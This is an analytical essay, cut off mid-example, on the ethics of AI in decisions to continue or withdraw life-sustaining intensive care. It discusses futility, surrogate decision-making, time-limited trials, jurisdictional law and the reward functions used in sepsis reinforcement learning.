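# Ethical trade-offs in medical AI decisions: saving life, prolonging suffering and what counts as a correct output

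## The choice between saving life and prolonging suffering, and what AI contributes to it

Life-sustaining treatment, such as mechanical ventilation, dialysis or drugs that keep up the blood pressure, is treatment that doctors expect the patient would soon die without. Doctors in intensive care regularly have to decide whether to continue it. The medical facts often don't settle the question, because treatment that may save a life also prolongs whatever the patient is going through, and people weigh the two differently. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,021 patients aged 80 or over in 21 European countries. Doctors withheld or withdrew some life-sustaining treatment in 27.2% of cases, more often in northern Europe than in the south and east. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to enter such decisions,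 through systems ranging from statistical models of survival to chatbots that can discuss a case. The main ethical questions are what these systems should aim at, whose values go into them, and what would make their output correct.

### A constructed case

In a hypothetical case, a patient of 70 is on a ventilator in intensive care and is not improving. Before admission, the patient was mildly frail, with a life expectancy of one to five years. To survive, the patient would need perhaps another couple of weeks of intensive care. They would then probably have a slightly weakened heart, moderately impaired lungs and a moderate disability, and need some help with daily life, but not dialysis or tube feeding. The patient is now suffering severely. They cannot take part in the decision, and nobody has yet found out whether they would accept living with that disability.

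These features come from a list that intensive care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals helped to draw up. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision tool built around that list. The doctors in the study chose among three options, which are also open here. The team can continue treatment with no set end. It can withdraw treatment, which means stopping the ventilator and keeping the patient comfortable, after which the patient will most likely die. Sviri and colleagues note that most ethical frameworks treat stopping a treatment as morally equivalent to never starting it, and neither as euthanasia. The third option is a time-limited trial, in which the team continues treatment for an agreed period (a week in the Amsterdam study) and then decides again based on the patient's progress.

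All intensive care involves watching whether the treatment works. In a time-limited trial, the clinicians also propose the plan openly and the patient or family agrees to it, according to *Defining the Time-limited Trial for Patients with Critical Illness* (Kruser, Ashana and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American Thoracic Society that drew on a survey of 100 clinicians, researchers and relatives of former patients. When the period ends, they may continue treatment aimed at recovery, switch to comfort care alone, or extend the trial. For the constructed patient, the goals might include breathing without the ventilator or waking up properly, which are among the examples in Rußwurm's (2025) review *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine*. Most expert recommendations are for a trial of about seven days. The evidence for any particular length is weak, and in one study of patients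 over 80, about 30% of the uncertainty about outcome remained on day seven.

### Where the four principles part

Medical ethics usually approaches such choices through four principles: autonomy (respect the patient's wishes), beneficence (do good), nonmaleficence (avoid harm) and justice (be fair to all). They don't yield a single answer for this patient. Beneficence favours continuing treatment if the good sought is a few more years of life, and withdrawing it if the good sought is relief from severe suffering. Nonmaleficence also supports both choices, because every further day on the ventilator hurts the patient, with no benefit if death comes anyway, while stopping now takes away a survival that the patient might have valued. Autonomy would settle much of the question, but nobody knows the patient's wishes.

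Justice matters little while the unit has free beds, but it can override everything else when the unit is full and someone with better prospects is waiting. In *Admission to intensive care*, a review about patients aged 80 and over, Joynt and Schwarz (2026) argue that doctors who must ration beds at admission have to set autonomy aside in favour of fair distribution.

A time-limited trial is often the natural compromise. Kruser and colleagues say it suits the many patients who want to live longer if possible, but not to spend a long time on machines if the chance of survival is low or the resulting life unacceptable. However, Donaldson (2021), in *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment*, argues that for people with a low chance of survival, a trial offers a small chance of benefit and a high chance of losing a good death. Rußwurm favours trials but partly agrees, and sees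 no value in them where the prognosis is dismal. The constructed patient's prognosis is uncertain, which is the situation trials are for, but a trial would still mean a week of severe suffering.

There is little evidence that trials help. Rußwurm found only one prospective study of their effects, at three public hospitals in California. It compared 113 patients treated before staff were trained in running trials with 96 treated afterwards. The stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days and the share of patients who underwent invasive procedures fell from 86% to 73%, while mortality stayed at about 58%. The investigators inferred that trials identify exactly the patients who gain nothing from further treatment. This interpretation is generous, because a study with about a hundred patients in each group could easily have missed a moderate rise or fall in deaths.

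### Who decides

Professional bodies in intensive care recommend shared decision-making, in which the clinician provides evidence, the patient explains what matters to them, and they choose together. This suits cases like this one, where more than one option is medically and ethically defensible. However, Joynt and Schwarz write that in most Western countries, patients may refuse life-saving treatment but have no right to treatment that doctors consider ineffective.

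In practice, shared decision-making is often incomplete. *Prevalence and predictors of shared decision-making in goals-of-care clinician-family meetings* scored 72 recorded family meetings at seven US hospitals and found all ten elements of shared decision-making in only 6% of them, though the median meeting had seven elements. One hospital supplied about two thirds of the recordings, so the 6% figure may reflect that hospital's practice more than US practice in general.

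Since the constructed patient cannot take part, a surrogate decides instead. Under US policy, as Sviri and colleagues summarise it, surrogates should choose what the patient would have chosen, or what is in the patient's best interests if nobody knows what the patient would have chosen. In a systematic review, surrogates mispredicted the patient's wishes in about a third of cases. *Shared Decision-Making With a Surrogate for Life-Sustaining Treatment of Critically Ill Patients* reports that about 19% of surrogates have moderate to severe long-term regret.

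The treatment patients receive can also differ from what their families want. In another study that Sviri and colleagues cite, relatives of patients aged 80 or over ranked comfort and as little suffering as possible first among their values, and the preservation of life at all costs last. Nearly 30% of those patients nonetheless spent more than a week on life-prolonging treatment, and half of that group died in hospital. Inertia may partly explain this. When clinicians and families remain unsure, most intensive care units continue aggressive treatment, often without reconsidering the decision, according to the study protocol *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*.

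Even a patient's clear earlier statement might not settle the decision. In the interview *Should AI Be Used in End-Of-Life Medical Decisions?*, Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs the Center for Bioethics at Harvard Medical School, points out that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury, even one that causes quadriplegia, than they had before it. This is a reason to treat a remark like "I would never want to live that way" with care, but not to ignore it.

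### Probability and utility

The choice is difficult partly because it combines two quantities. Probability is how likely an outcome is, and utility is a number for how good or bad that outcome is to someone. Decision analysts have kept the two separate since the 1950s, and Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that builders of medical AI need to return to this practice.

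Suppose the doctors agree on a 40% chance that the patient survives with the expected disability. For someone who would gladly accept help with washing and dressing in exchange for a few more years, that may be ample reason to continue. Another patient with the same condition and the same odds might regard such dependence as worse than death. If the chance were 80%, the case for treating the first patient would be stronger, but the case for treating the second would be weaker, because treatment would be more likely to produce the outcome that patient fears. Better forecasting would not remove this difference. Joynt and Schwarz cite a large body of mostly Western research in which older people rate permanent dependency as worse than death, along with several studies in which many older people place a high value on staying alive.

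### Three kinds of system

Outcome prediction models estimate only the probability of death or disability, using data such as the patient's age, diagnosis and laboratory values. One model that Rußwurm discusses learned from the data of 20,000 intensive care patients and reached an area under the curve of 0.85 after 48 hours. This means that if we randomly pick one patient who died and one who survived, the model gives the higher risk to the one who died 85% of the time. Although the model ranks patients well, Rußwurm considers this insufficient for stopping treatment in an individual case, because the model will misjudge some patients and withdrawal can't be undone.

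Doctors also misjudge survival. In a study of patients with obstructive lung disease, clinicians predicted 10% survival where 40% survived. Joynt and Schwarz judge doctors to be about as accurate as many common scoring systems, and occasionally better. However good the forecast, someone still has to decide how to act on it. *Prognosticating the outcome of intensive care in older patients*, a review of prediction models, stresses that this takes further judgments, including what threshold should separate one action from another.

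Other systems recommend a treatment, so their designers must decide in advance how to judge each outcome. They can write a rule that scores outcomes and have the system learn from it, or they can have the system learn from doctors' choices. Thoral and colleagues used doctors' choices. They had 36 doctors each judge 25 hypothetical cases, and the resulting tool shows users what percentage of their peers would choose each option for a given patient. The tool does not give advice, partly to avoid pressing the majority view on the user. But telling a doctor that most colleagues would withdraw treatment is close to recommending it, and that recommendation reflects the values of the 36 doctors. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, warn that when a design fixes such values, patients can lose both the chance to make the judgment themselves and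 some of the options they might have chosen.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, advise in prose, and their values are harder to locate. Yu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the case of a short but otherwise healthy 14-year-old boy whose treatment with growth hormone is controversial, and told it to respond in turn as the treating doctor, the insurance company and the boy's parents. One sentence of instruction was enough to make it take each party's perspective. Without any instruction, the model still gives a default answer, whose slant comes from the training data and from the people the developer pays to write and rank sample responses. About 40 contractors did this for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. A surrogate who types in the constructed case without saying what the patient would have wanted will get fluent advice that leans one way or another because of people who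 never considered this patient.

### Five meanings of "correct"

A program that looks for fractures on X-rays can be right or wrong in a fairly simple sense. For the constructed patient, however, "correct" might mean at least five different things, and an output can be correct in one sense but not in another.

A correct output might be one that matched what happened. This definition suits predictive systems up to a point. Suppose a system predicts a high risk of death, the team withdraws the ventilator because of that prediction, and the patient dies. The prediction counts as a success, although nobody will ever know what would have happened with another week of ventilation. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and warn that such deaths enter the records used to train later systems, so the predicted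 outlook for similar patients gets worse each time. The outcome also shows only whether the prediction was accurate, not whether the decision was right. If a patient survives with exactly the disability the system predicted and finds it unbearable, the decision to continue treatment may still have been a mistake.

Agreement with most experts is easier to measure. The coefficients that Thoral and colleagues publish allow a calculation for this patient, which is not among the results they report themselves:

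| | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient would possibly accept the disability | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| Patient would most likely not accept it | 4% | 21% | 76% |

(The second row adds up to more than 100% because of rounding.) The experts' most common answer changes with the patient's values, so a system that doesn't know those values can match it only by luck. In the upper row no answer has a majority, and an evaluator who marked "trial" as correct would be marking as wrong what 54% of the doctors would do. The doctors were about half of the 75 invited, and they judged imaginary patients with no named disease. In similar experiments, members of the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors did. Thoral and colleagues also warn that their tool may entrench majority opinion.

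The guidelines a developer might turn to instead largely concern *how* to make this decision. The *European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines on end of life* (2024) cover structured family conferences and protocols for managing conflict. Under the US policy statement quoted in *A case for preference-sensitive decision timelines to aid shared decision-making*, clinicians should share major decisions that personal values may affect. By that standard, the best response to the constructed case is probably to ask what the patient would have wanted before naming any option. If the model has to name one, "trial" has an edge because expert bodies support time-limited trials under uncertainty.

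That advantage disappears if a correct output is one that is faithful to this patient's values. Suppose the patient, while in good health, had repeatedly told the surrogate that they would not accept a life of needing help. Withdrawal is then the right output, even if a trial would have ended in survival, and even though about a quarter of the doctors in the calculation would not withdraw. For a patient who would accept the disability, "withdraw" is hard to defend, yet another quarter or so of the doctors would choose it. Of the five standards, this one has the best claim to priority in a decision about someone's own life. It is also the hardest to check, because the only person who knows those values first-hand is unconscious and the surrogate may be mistaken.

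Finally, an output might be correct because it came out of a fair procedure. Prince and colleagues describe this as one of the main ways of handling disputes that no agreed definition of futile treatment can resolve. The German intensive care association's policy statement, *Limits to the appropriateness of intensive care*, asks that everyone concerned take part and that any member of the team, whatever their rank, be free to question the plan. A right of appeal also matters, and *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* criticises Brazil's national rules on admission to intensive care for lacking one. If the surrogate insisted on continuing and the team wanted to stop, such a process might lead them to agree on a trial, which would be legitimate even if the patient died on its fifth day. Critics reply that a hospital committee often just moves the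 decision from one group of doctors to another. Developers face a different problem, because the standard can't be applied to the output alone. A system could recommend the option a fair hearing would have reached and still fail the standard if the family couldn't contest it.

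## Separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values

Suppose the hypothetical patient's surrogate wants treatment to continue indefinitely, while the doctors want to withdraw the ventilator. They may disagree about the patient's chances, about what the patient would have wanted, or about whether a life dependent on help from others is worth two more weeks of suffering. An AI system might improve the estimate of the chances, and perhaps the guess about the patient's wishes, but it can't determine whether the life is worth the suffering.

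Doctors often call treatment they want to stop "futile", which makes it harder to tell disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. A doctor may call a treatment futile because the patient is unlikely to leave hospital alive, but Wilkinson (2013) points out in *Futile treatment* that the patient may still want it for the chance of living to see a new grandchild. The doctor and patient then agree on the odds but disagree about the goal. The American Medical Association's ethics council acknowledged in a 1996 report, *Medical Futility in End-of-Life Care*, that the meaning of "futility" inherently involves a value judgment. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2011) add in *Knowing when to stop* that the best way to resolve the dispute may depend on why the treatment was judged futile.

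Occasionally the facts nearly settle a disagreement. In 2015, five intensive care societies reserved the term "strictly futile" for treatment that can't achieve its physiological goal. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy* gives the example of an antibiotic used against bacteria known to resist it. The societies used "potentially inappropriate" for treatment that might achieve its physiological goal but is ethically questionable. The constructed patient's ventilator gets oxygen into the blood, so it isn't strictly futile. It is harder to say whether it is inappropriate, because the 2015 statement gives examples but no clear definition, according to the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions* (2016).

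### When the chance seems too small

On a quantitative conception, treatment is futile when the probability or size of the benefit is too low. Prince and colleagues split this into a factual question, how likely the benefit is, and a normative one, how low is too low. AI can help with the factual question. A model in Taiwan, for example, predicted death within 30 days, 90 days and one year among patients on ventilators. Such a forecast might correct a surrogate who is too hopeful, or a doctor who is too sure that treatment will fail.

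Where to set the cut-off is a separate question. Prince and colleagues mention 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% as possible thresholds and call them arbitrary. They add that a patient may reasonably want treatment with a very low chance of success if the alternative is certain death.

One well-known proposal is to call a treatment futile once it has failed in the last 100 cases. This test involves a value judgment as well as a factual one. A treatment that works for 3% of patients would still fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so anyone who adopts the rule accepts that, of every hundred patients denied treatment, a few might have benefited. Defenders of the rule reply that the alternative is to put the other 97 or so through a painful treatment for nothing. Both sides can accept the arithmetic and still disagree about whether helping a few patients justifies the suffering of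 the rest. Self-fulfilling predictions may also distort the record of past failures.

If the hypothetical patient has a 40% chance of survival, as the doctors supposed earlier, the patient is far from meeting any of these thresholds, so a doctor who calls the ventilator futile must have some other reason.

### When the resulting life seems too poor

That reason may be the quality of the life that treatment would preserve. On a qualitative conception of futility, treatment can be futile even if it works. Prince and colleagues give the example of surgery for a blocked bowel in a permanently unconscious patient, who would remain unaware even if the operation succeeded. For a patient who will wake up, applying this conception means someone must decide what quality of life is acceptable, and to whom.

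A model could estimate whether the hypothetical patient will be able to wash, dress and live at home, but it couldn't establish that needing help with these things makes life not worth living. How *this patient* would regard such a life is a factual question about the patient's values. Relatives may remember relevant conversations, and researchers have proposed models that predict an incapacitated patient's preferences.

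Wilkinson thinks doctors have no special authority to weigh the benefits and burdens of treatment for a patient. Philosophers disagree about how to do this, so he considers it unjustifiably paternalistic to put the medical view above the patient's. Savulescu, whose argument Prince and colleagues summarise, goes further and says we should generally presume that treatment is in the patient's interest, because nobody can guarantee that it will fail, while withdrawing it guarantees a worse outcome. But this assumes that death is the worse outcome, which some people dispute when they say they would rather die than be permanently dependent.

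Prince and colleagues suggest an online tool that would combine the patient's history and prognosis with each side's goals, produce a table of agreements and differences, and flag factual errors and unrealistic expectations. For the constructed patient, the table might show that the surrogate expects a full recovery. That would be useful to know, but it might not end the dispute, because families also ask for treatment out of religious belief or because they would feel guilty about ending a life. A surrogate who believes that life must always be preserved hasn't made a mistake about the prognosis, so a tool that listed this belief as an unrealistic expectation would misclassify it.

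Sometimes a surrogate's values are clear but the patient's have been overlooked. Wilkinson describes John, a patient with cancer and multiple organ failure, whose son wanted treatment to continue. John's recent behaviour suggested that he would not have wanted this, and other relatives seemed to agree. Wilkinson recommends looking for a different surrogate in such cases. No one needs to decide whether the son's values are wrong if they aren't John's.

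### When other patients need the bed

Wilkinson accepts only two ethical reasons for refusing treatment that a patient or surrogate requests. Either the treatment would harm the patient, or it would harm other patients by using resources they need. He considers the second reason arguably the stronger, because it rests on J. S. Mill's widely held principle that society may limit a person's freedom to prevent harm to others. A doctor who gives this reason doesn't have to claim to know what is good for the patient. Wilkinson argues that the strongest reason to refuse to try to restart John's heart is that the attempt might succeed and John would then need an intensive care bed.

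This is an argument for rationing, which differs from futility. According to Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri (2016), in *Medical futility and its challenges*, a futile treatment is useless to the patient whatever it costs. A rationed treatment would help the patient but is withheld because of its cost or the needs of others. Prince and colleagues write that doctors sometimes tell patients that treatment is futile when they are withholding it mainly because it is too expensive. The family will naturally argue about the prognosis, but a better forecast won't settle the disagreement, because the doctors' main reason was cost.

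AI can predict costs as well as outcomes, though Prince and colleagues know of no model that evaluates both at once. One approach they describe is to rank patients separately by cost and by likelihood of success, then multiply the two ranks. The invented example below shows how much this apparently neutral formula affects which patients get priority. A lower product means higher priority.

| Patient | Cost | Cost rank | Chance of success | Success rank | Product |
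|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €20,000 | 1 | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| B | €21,000 | 2 | 60% | 2 | 4 |
| C | €22,000 | 3 | 61% | 1 | 3 |

The formula ranks patient A above patient B, even though B costs only €1,000 more to treat and is six times as likely to benefit. It does not account for the size of these differences and gives cost and success equal weight, and no data show that this is fair.

Another metric compares the cost of treatment with the quality-adjusted life years it is expected to produce, which are years of life weighted by their quality. This keeps the sizes of the differences, but someone must decide how much a year with a disability counts. Prince and colleagues also warn that cost-effectiveness can disadvantage groups whose conditions are expensive to treat because researchers have neglected them. They suggest that a model could instead show results under several standards of fairness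 and leave the choice to people with the authority to make it.

### When the parties turn to a procedure

The Society of Critical Care Medicine and four other organisations endorse a seven-step process for disputes about potentially inappropriate treatment. According to an American Thoracic Society pocket guide to their statement, part of the reason is that there are generally no clear rules about which treatments are appropriate, and the patients are vulnerable because they can't speak for themselves and can rarely choose another doctor.

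Prince and colleagues look at dispute-resolution software from other fields. In a divorce, each spouse can use a program called Family Winner to rate how much they value each disputed item, and an algorithm then divides the items. This makes sense when one person cares more about the house and the other about the car, but a ventilator can't be divided this way. A time-limited trial is probably the nearest equivalent, though it mostly postpones the choice rather than dividing anything. Another program, ReConsider, helps people restructure their positions until they agree or accept that they can't, which seems a better fit for intensive care.

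A more ambitious proposal is for a hospital to survey its local community about end-of-life trade-offs, and for a model to compare each dispute with the results and indicate whether the family's request is reasonable. Such a survey could show how common a view is, and might reveal that few patients share their doctors' standard. But a rare view is not necessarily unreasonable. A family from a small religious community could score badly just because few of its neighbours share its faith. Prince and colleagues accept that the line between reasonable and unreasonable disagreement is hard to draw.

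### Whether AI can help before anyone agrees on futility

Prince and colleagues argue that AI can help even though there is no agreed concept of futility. Hospitals already make these decisions under one conception or another, so we can ask whether a tool improves decisions by the standard a hospital already applies. This argument mostly works for forecasts. A better estimate of the constructed patient's survival would help both a doctor with a cut-off in mind and a surrogate thinking about the patient's goals.

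Separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values works less well when someone has to build the tool. Developers must choose an outcome to predict, and hospital records show who died far more reliably than who found their later life unbearable. If a hospital buys a mortality model, its meetings may start to focus on survival, even when the family's main concern is disability. The developer's choice of outcome has then partly decided the question of futility, even though people still disagree about it.

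Evidence on using AI in these disputes is also limited. Prince and colleagues describe such use as largely theoretical and call for tests of whether it reduces disagreement. They say any such tool must be at least as accurate as the alternatives, but that accuracy alone would not justify using it. For example, patients might prefer a relative to decide for them even if they knew the relative would be less accurate than a model.

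They also worry that a dispute between doctor and patient could become three-sided if a model's prediction differs from the doctor's. In their view, the model's prediction might carry the most weight at an institution that puts medical opinion first, if the model has a better record than the doctor. At one that puts the patient's preferences first, the prediction may matter little, though the doctor could offer a poor prognosis as a reason for the patient to reconsider.

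For a forecast, the worry seems exaggerated. Suppose the doctors put the hypothetical patient's chance of survival at 40% and a model puts it at 25%. If the doctors would stop treatment at either figure and the surrogate would continue it at either, the difference doesn't affect what anyone would choose, and they can leave it unresolved. If any of them would choose differently at 25% than at 40%, it's worth finding out why the estimates differ. The model may have been trained on patients unlike this one, or the doctors may have overlooked something.

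The worry is more serious for a system that recommends withdrawal or rates a family's request as unreasonable. Its output already contains a judgment about how to weigh survival against suffering, and the surrogate can't ask it to defend that judgment the way they could ask a doctor. Prince and colleagues expect AI to complicate some disputes and shorten others, but they have no data on which will happen more often.

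### Who may end treatment

If the disagreement remains, the outcome may depend on where the hospital is. Truog (2005) observed in *Medical Futility in Intensive Care* that Europe and North America had taken very different approaches to patients' rights to refuse and to demand treatment. In the Netherlands, doctors generally need consent to give treatment but not to stop treatment they consider medically pointless, and the family can object to that decision but not veto it.

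Prince and colleagues summarise Texas law as letting doctors withdraw futile treatment after consulting an ethics committee. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023) requires much more. When a doctor refuses a surrogate's request for life-sustaining treatment, a committee that excludes that doctor must review the refusal, and treatment continues in the meantime. The surrogate gets at least seven days' written notice of the meeting, may attend with relatives and a lawyer, and receives the decision and reasons in writing. If the committee supports the doctor, the hospital must try to transfer the patient to someone willing to provide the treatment.

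The obligation to continue life-sustaining treatment normally ends 25 days after a formal notice, though separate rules protect tube feeding. A court may extend this period only if the evidence shows a reasonable expectation of finding a willing doctor or hospital. The judge therefore answers a factual question about transfer and doesn't decide whether the committee was right about the treatment.

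Texas also forbids the committee to judge the patient's quality of life. The committee may consider whether treatment would cause substantial, irremediable and objectively measurable pain that the benefit does not outweigh. Under the statute, this is not a judgment about quality of life, but weighing pain against benefit still requires a value judgment. For the constructed patient, the committee couldn't rely on the expected disability. It could consider their pain, but only if doctors could not relieve it. The patient's own wishes would count against treatment if they were "clearly documented", so a casual remark to the surrogate might not be enough.

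In Canada, according to Prince and colleagues, doctors may not withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own. They must try to resolve the conflict with the patient's surrogate, and the surrogate or an independent board makes the final decision. This summary relies on a 2017 law review article. It fits Ontario, which has such a board, better than the country as a whole, because the provinces make most health law.

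These differences affect how doctors and committees can use an AI forecast. A prediction of severe disability might support a Dutch doctor's decision to stop treatment. In Texas, the committee couldn't give it as the reason for stopping, and in Ontario, a doctor might use it to persuade a surrogate but not to overrule one. The rules may also affect the training data, because past decisions to withdraw treatment depended partly on what local law allowed. Prince and colleagues note that most medical AI is trained on data from the United States, and they recommend local data and validation.

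### One patient, different advice

Yu and colleagues put a growth-hormone case to GPT-4, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. The case shows how advice can change while the medical facts stay the same. They introduced it in 2024 by contrasting two boys. The first is eight years old, very short, has almost no growth hormone and carries a mutation that explains why. Treating him with the hormone is uncontroversial.

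The second is the 14-year-old from the test. He is at the 10th percentile of height for boys his age and has no known condition that would explain it. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a stimulation test. The usual cut-off for a normal result is 10 in the United States but 7 in many other countries, so whether he has a deficiency depends partly on where he lives.

Yu and colleagues argue that at least half of the controversy comes from something other than the cut-off. The boy might think even a possible two centimetres would be worth the effort. His doctor might worry more about two years of daily injections, with rare side effects and probably little or no gain in height.

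Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) covered a conference where Isaac Kohane, a co-author of the paper, later described the results. GPT-4 recommended treatment when told to answer as a specialist in children's hormones, but gave a scientifically grounded case for refusing to pay when told to answer as the health insurer's representative. Since both answers had scientific support, a dispute isn't necessarily about facts just because people give scientific reasons.

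This demonstration used a single case, and in a separate test in which Kohane asked models which of two patients should have priority, GPT-4 sometimes gave contradictory answers. Anyone who repeats the exercise with a current model should therefore ask the question several times in each role before concluding that the role changed the answer. It's also worth checking whether the forecasts change with the role. If the constructed patient's chance of survival is 40% when the model answers as the doctor and 60% when it answers as the surrogate, at least one forecast is wrong, because the patient's odds don't depend on the role.

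### Sorting the dispute at the bedside

The surrogate and the doctors of the constructed patient could sort out their disagreement in the following order.

1. **Ask each side what it hopes to achieve.** The surrogate wants the patient to come home, even if they need help there. The doctors want to end severe suffering that they don't think the likely result justifies.

2. **Compare the forecasts.** The doctors expect a 40% chance of survival, with a moderate disability. The surrogate believes that the chance is 80% and that the patient will recover fully. A second medical opinion or a well-tested prediction model is useful at this point.

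3. **Ask each side what it would choose if the other's forecast were correct.** If the surrogate would agree to stop at 40%, the dispute is mainly about the prognosis, and better evidence might resolve it. Suppose instead that the surrogate would continue even at 10%, and the doctors would stop even at 80% because of the suffering. More precise forecasting would then be a waste of time.

4. **Find out what the patient would have wanted, and keep this apart from what the surrogate wants.** Nobody has yet done this for the constructed patient. The team could ask other relatives, the family doctor and old friends what the patient used to say about illness and dependence. If their accounts clearly contradict the surrogate's request, the team should ask whether someone else ought to speak for the patient.

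5. **Ask whether the doctors' view depends on beds or money.** The unit has free beds, so the answer should be no. If it were full, the doctors would have to say so openly and apply the hospital's allocation policy, without presenting scarcity as a poor prognosis.

6. **Take whatever disagreement is left to a fair procedure.** If the patient's wishes are still unknown, a one-week trial would give the team time to look for them, at the cost of another week of suffering. If the search finds nothing and the two sides still disagree when the week ends, the case goes to the committee, board or court that has authority where the patient is being treated.

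## Choosing what the system is trained to predict or achieve

The developer of any AI system on the ward chose what it should predict or achieve without knowing anything about the hypothetical patient. That choice was made months or years before the patient's surrogate and doctors discuss what they hope for. If the developer counted survival as success and death as failure, the system will favour survival even for someone who would rather die than depend on others.

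The choice is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where developers have to write it down as numbers. The program learns a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to every condition a patient might be in. A reward function adds points for some events and subtracts them for others, and the program searches for the policy with the highest expected total. A standard medical test case is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every few hours, the program recommends a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. It learns from old hospital records because experimenting on patients would be unethical.

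### Counting survivors

The AI Clinician, a sepsis system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, had about the simplest reward function possible. It added 100 points if the patient survived and subtracted 100 if the patient died, with no points for anything in between. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a review, describes such all-or-nothing rewards as simpler and harder to get wrong than rewards based on organ function. But because the points come only at the end, the program needs more data to work out which doses helped.

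Developers also have to define survival. For the AI Clinician, it meant being alive 90 days after sepsis began. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) prefer survival until discharge from intensive care when they test rewards of this type. They argue that a program should be judged only on what it controls, because penalising it for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly teach it that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. This is a reasonable point about learning, but under their definition a patient who leaves intensive care and dies on a general ward a week later counts as a complete success.

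### Adding points for test results

Other systems also reward progress along the way. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, gave 15 points if the patient survived intensive care and subtracted 15 if not. At each earlier step, they scored two measurements. The SOFA score rates organ failure from 0 to 24, with higher numbers for worse failure. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The reward for one step was the sum of three terms:

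- −0.025 if SOFA stayed the same and was above zero
- −0.125 × (change in SOFA)
- −2 × tanh(change in lactate)

Because tanh levels off, lactate cannot add or subtract more than 2 points in one step. Raghu and colleagues chose the constants to keep the step rewards from outweighing the final reward.

The constants also determine how much lactate counts relative to SOFA. If lactate falls by 1 unit, the program earns a reward of about 1.5. The patient's SOFA score would have to improve by 12 points, half the scale, in a single step to earn the same reward. Few doctors would weigh the two that way, and keeping the step rewards small doesn't require this weighting.

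Two later papers use different reward functions. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a change in SOFA eight times the weight it has in the 2017 function, leaves the weight on lactate unchanged, and sets the final reward at plus or minus 25. It reports that several sets of constants were tried before these were chosen. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) keeps the 2017 constants but measures survival at 90 days. We can compare such functions by calculating how large a drop in the chance of survival would reduce the reward as much as a given change in lactate or SOFA. In the 2017 function, a one-unit rise in lactate is equivalent to losing 5 percentage points of survival, and a one-point rise in SOFA is equivalent to losing 0.4. In the 2022 function, the figures are about 3 for lactate and at least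 2 for SOFA.

Step rewards can also change which policy scores highest. Suppose a patient's lactate rises by 3 units in one step and then falls by 1 unit in each of the next three. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the lactate term in the 2017 formula has added about 2.6 points, because tanh shrinks the single large rise more than the three small falls. A program trained to maximise points could therefore choose treatment that leads to a crisis and a slow recovery over treatment that keeps the patient stable. This example is calculated from the formula, and a trained system might never behave this way.

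Xu and colleagues describe a known safeguard, in which developers give every patient state a single health value and reward only the change in that value, with a small adjustment for time. Gains and losses then cancel when a patient leaves a state and returns to it, and the best policy stays the same. According to the 2021 review, the sepsis formula doesn't meet this condition.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 2017 constants to train SepsisAgent, a language model that simulates the effects of several doses before recommending one. The paper adds a 10-point penalty for violating sepsis guidelines, a third of the 30-point gap between survival and death.

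Wu and colleagues also show the risk of optimizing for short-term improvement. They gave three general-purpose language models the same simulator as SepsisAgent but not its special training. In a sample of 241 cases, these models made overdosing errors in 7% to 10%, typically by favoring an immediate rise in blood pressure without accounting for later harm from the drugs or fluid. SepsisAgent made such errors in 0.8%. Four reviewers with training in emergency medicine checked the errors, but the treatment was all simulated.

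### What the scores leave out

None of these reward functions includes pain, breathlessness or fear, or measures whether the patient agreed to the treatment or could later walk, wash or recognise their family. The program could hardly learn about some of these things, because its data don't contain them. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists the 48 variables that describe a patient in its system. They include 24 laboratory values and 11 vital signs, but no measure of pain and nothing about what the patient would have wanted.

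The list of possible actions also limits what a system can recommend. Tan and colleagues' system and SepsisAgent both choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Neither can recommend stopping the ventilator and keeping the patient comfortable, or asking the surrogate what the patient valued. For the constructed patient, either system could keep adjusting the blood pressure drugs for two weeks without addressing the question that the surrogate and the doctors disagree about.

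If a system only adjusts doses, it is fair to defend it on the grounds that people still decide whether to treat at all. This defence is weaker if a hospital uses the system's estimate of a patient's prospects as a reason to continue treatment, because that estimate assumes the goal is survival. Researchers have also extended the plus-or-minus-100 reward to ventilator settings, and Xu and colleagues tried it on dialysis. In both areas, people often disagree about how much treatment a patient should endure.

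### The price of a burdensome day

Leaving suffering out of a reward function gives it zero weight. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system must choose between two policies for patients like the one in this case. Under policy X, 60% of patients survive, and the average patient has 20 days of severe pain or distress. Under policy Y, 55% survive, and the average is 6 such days.

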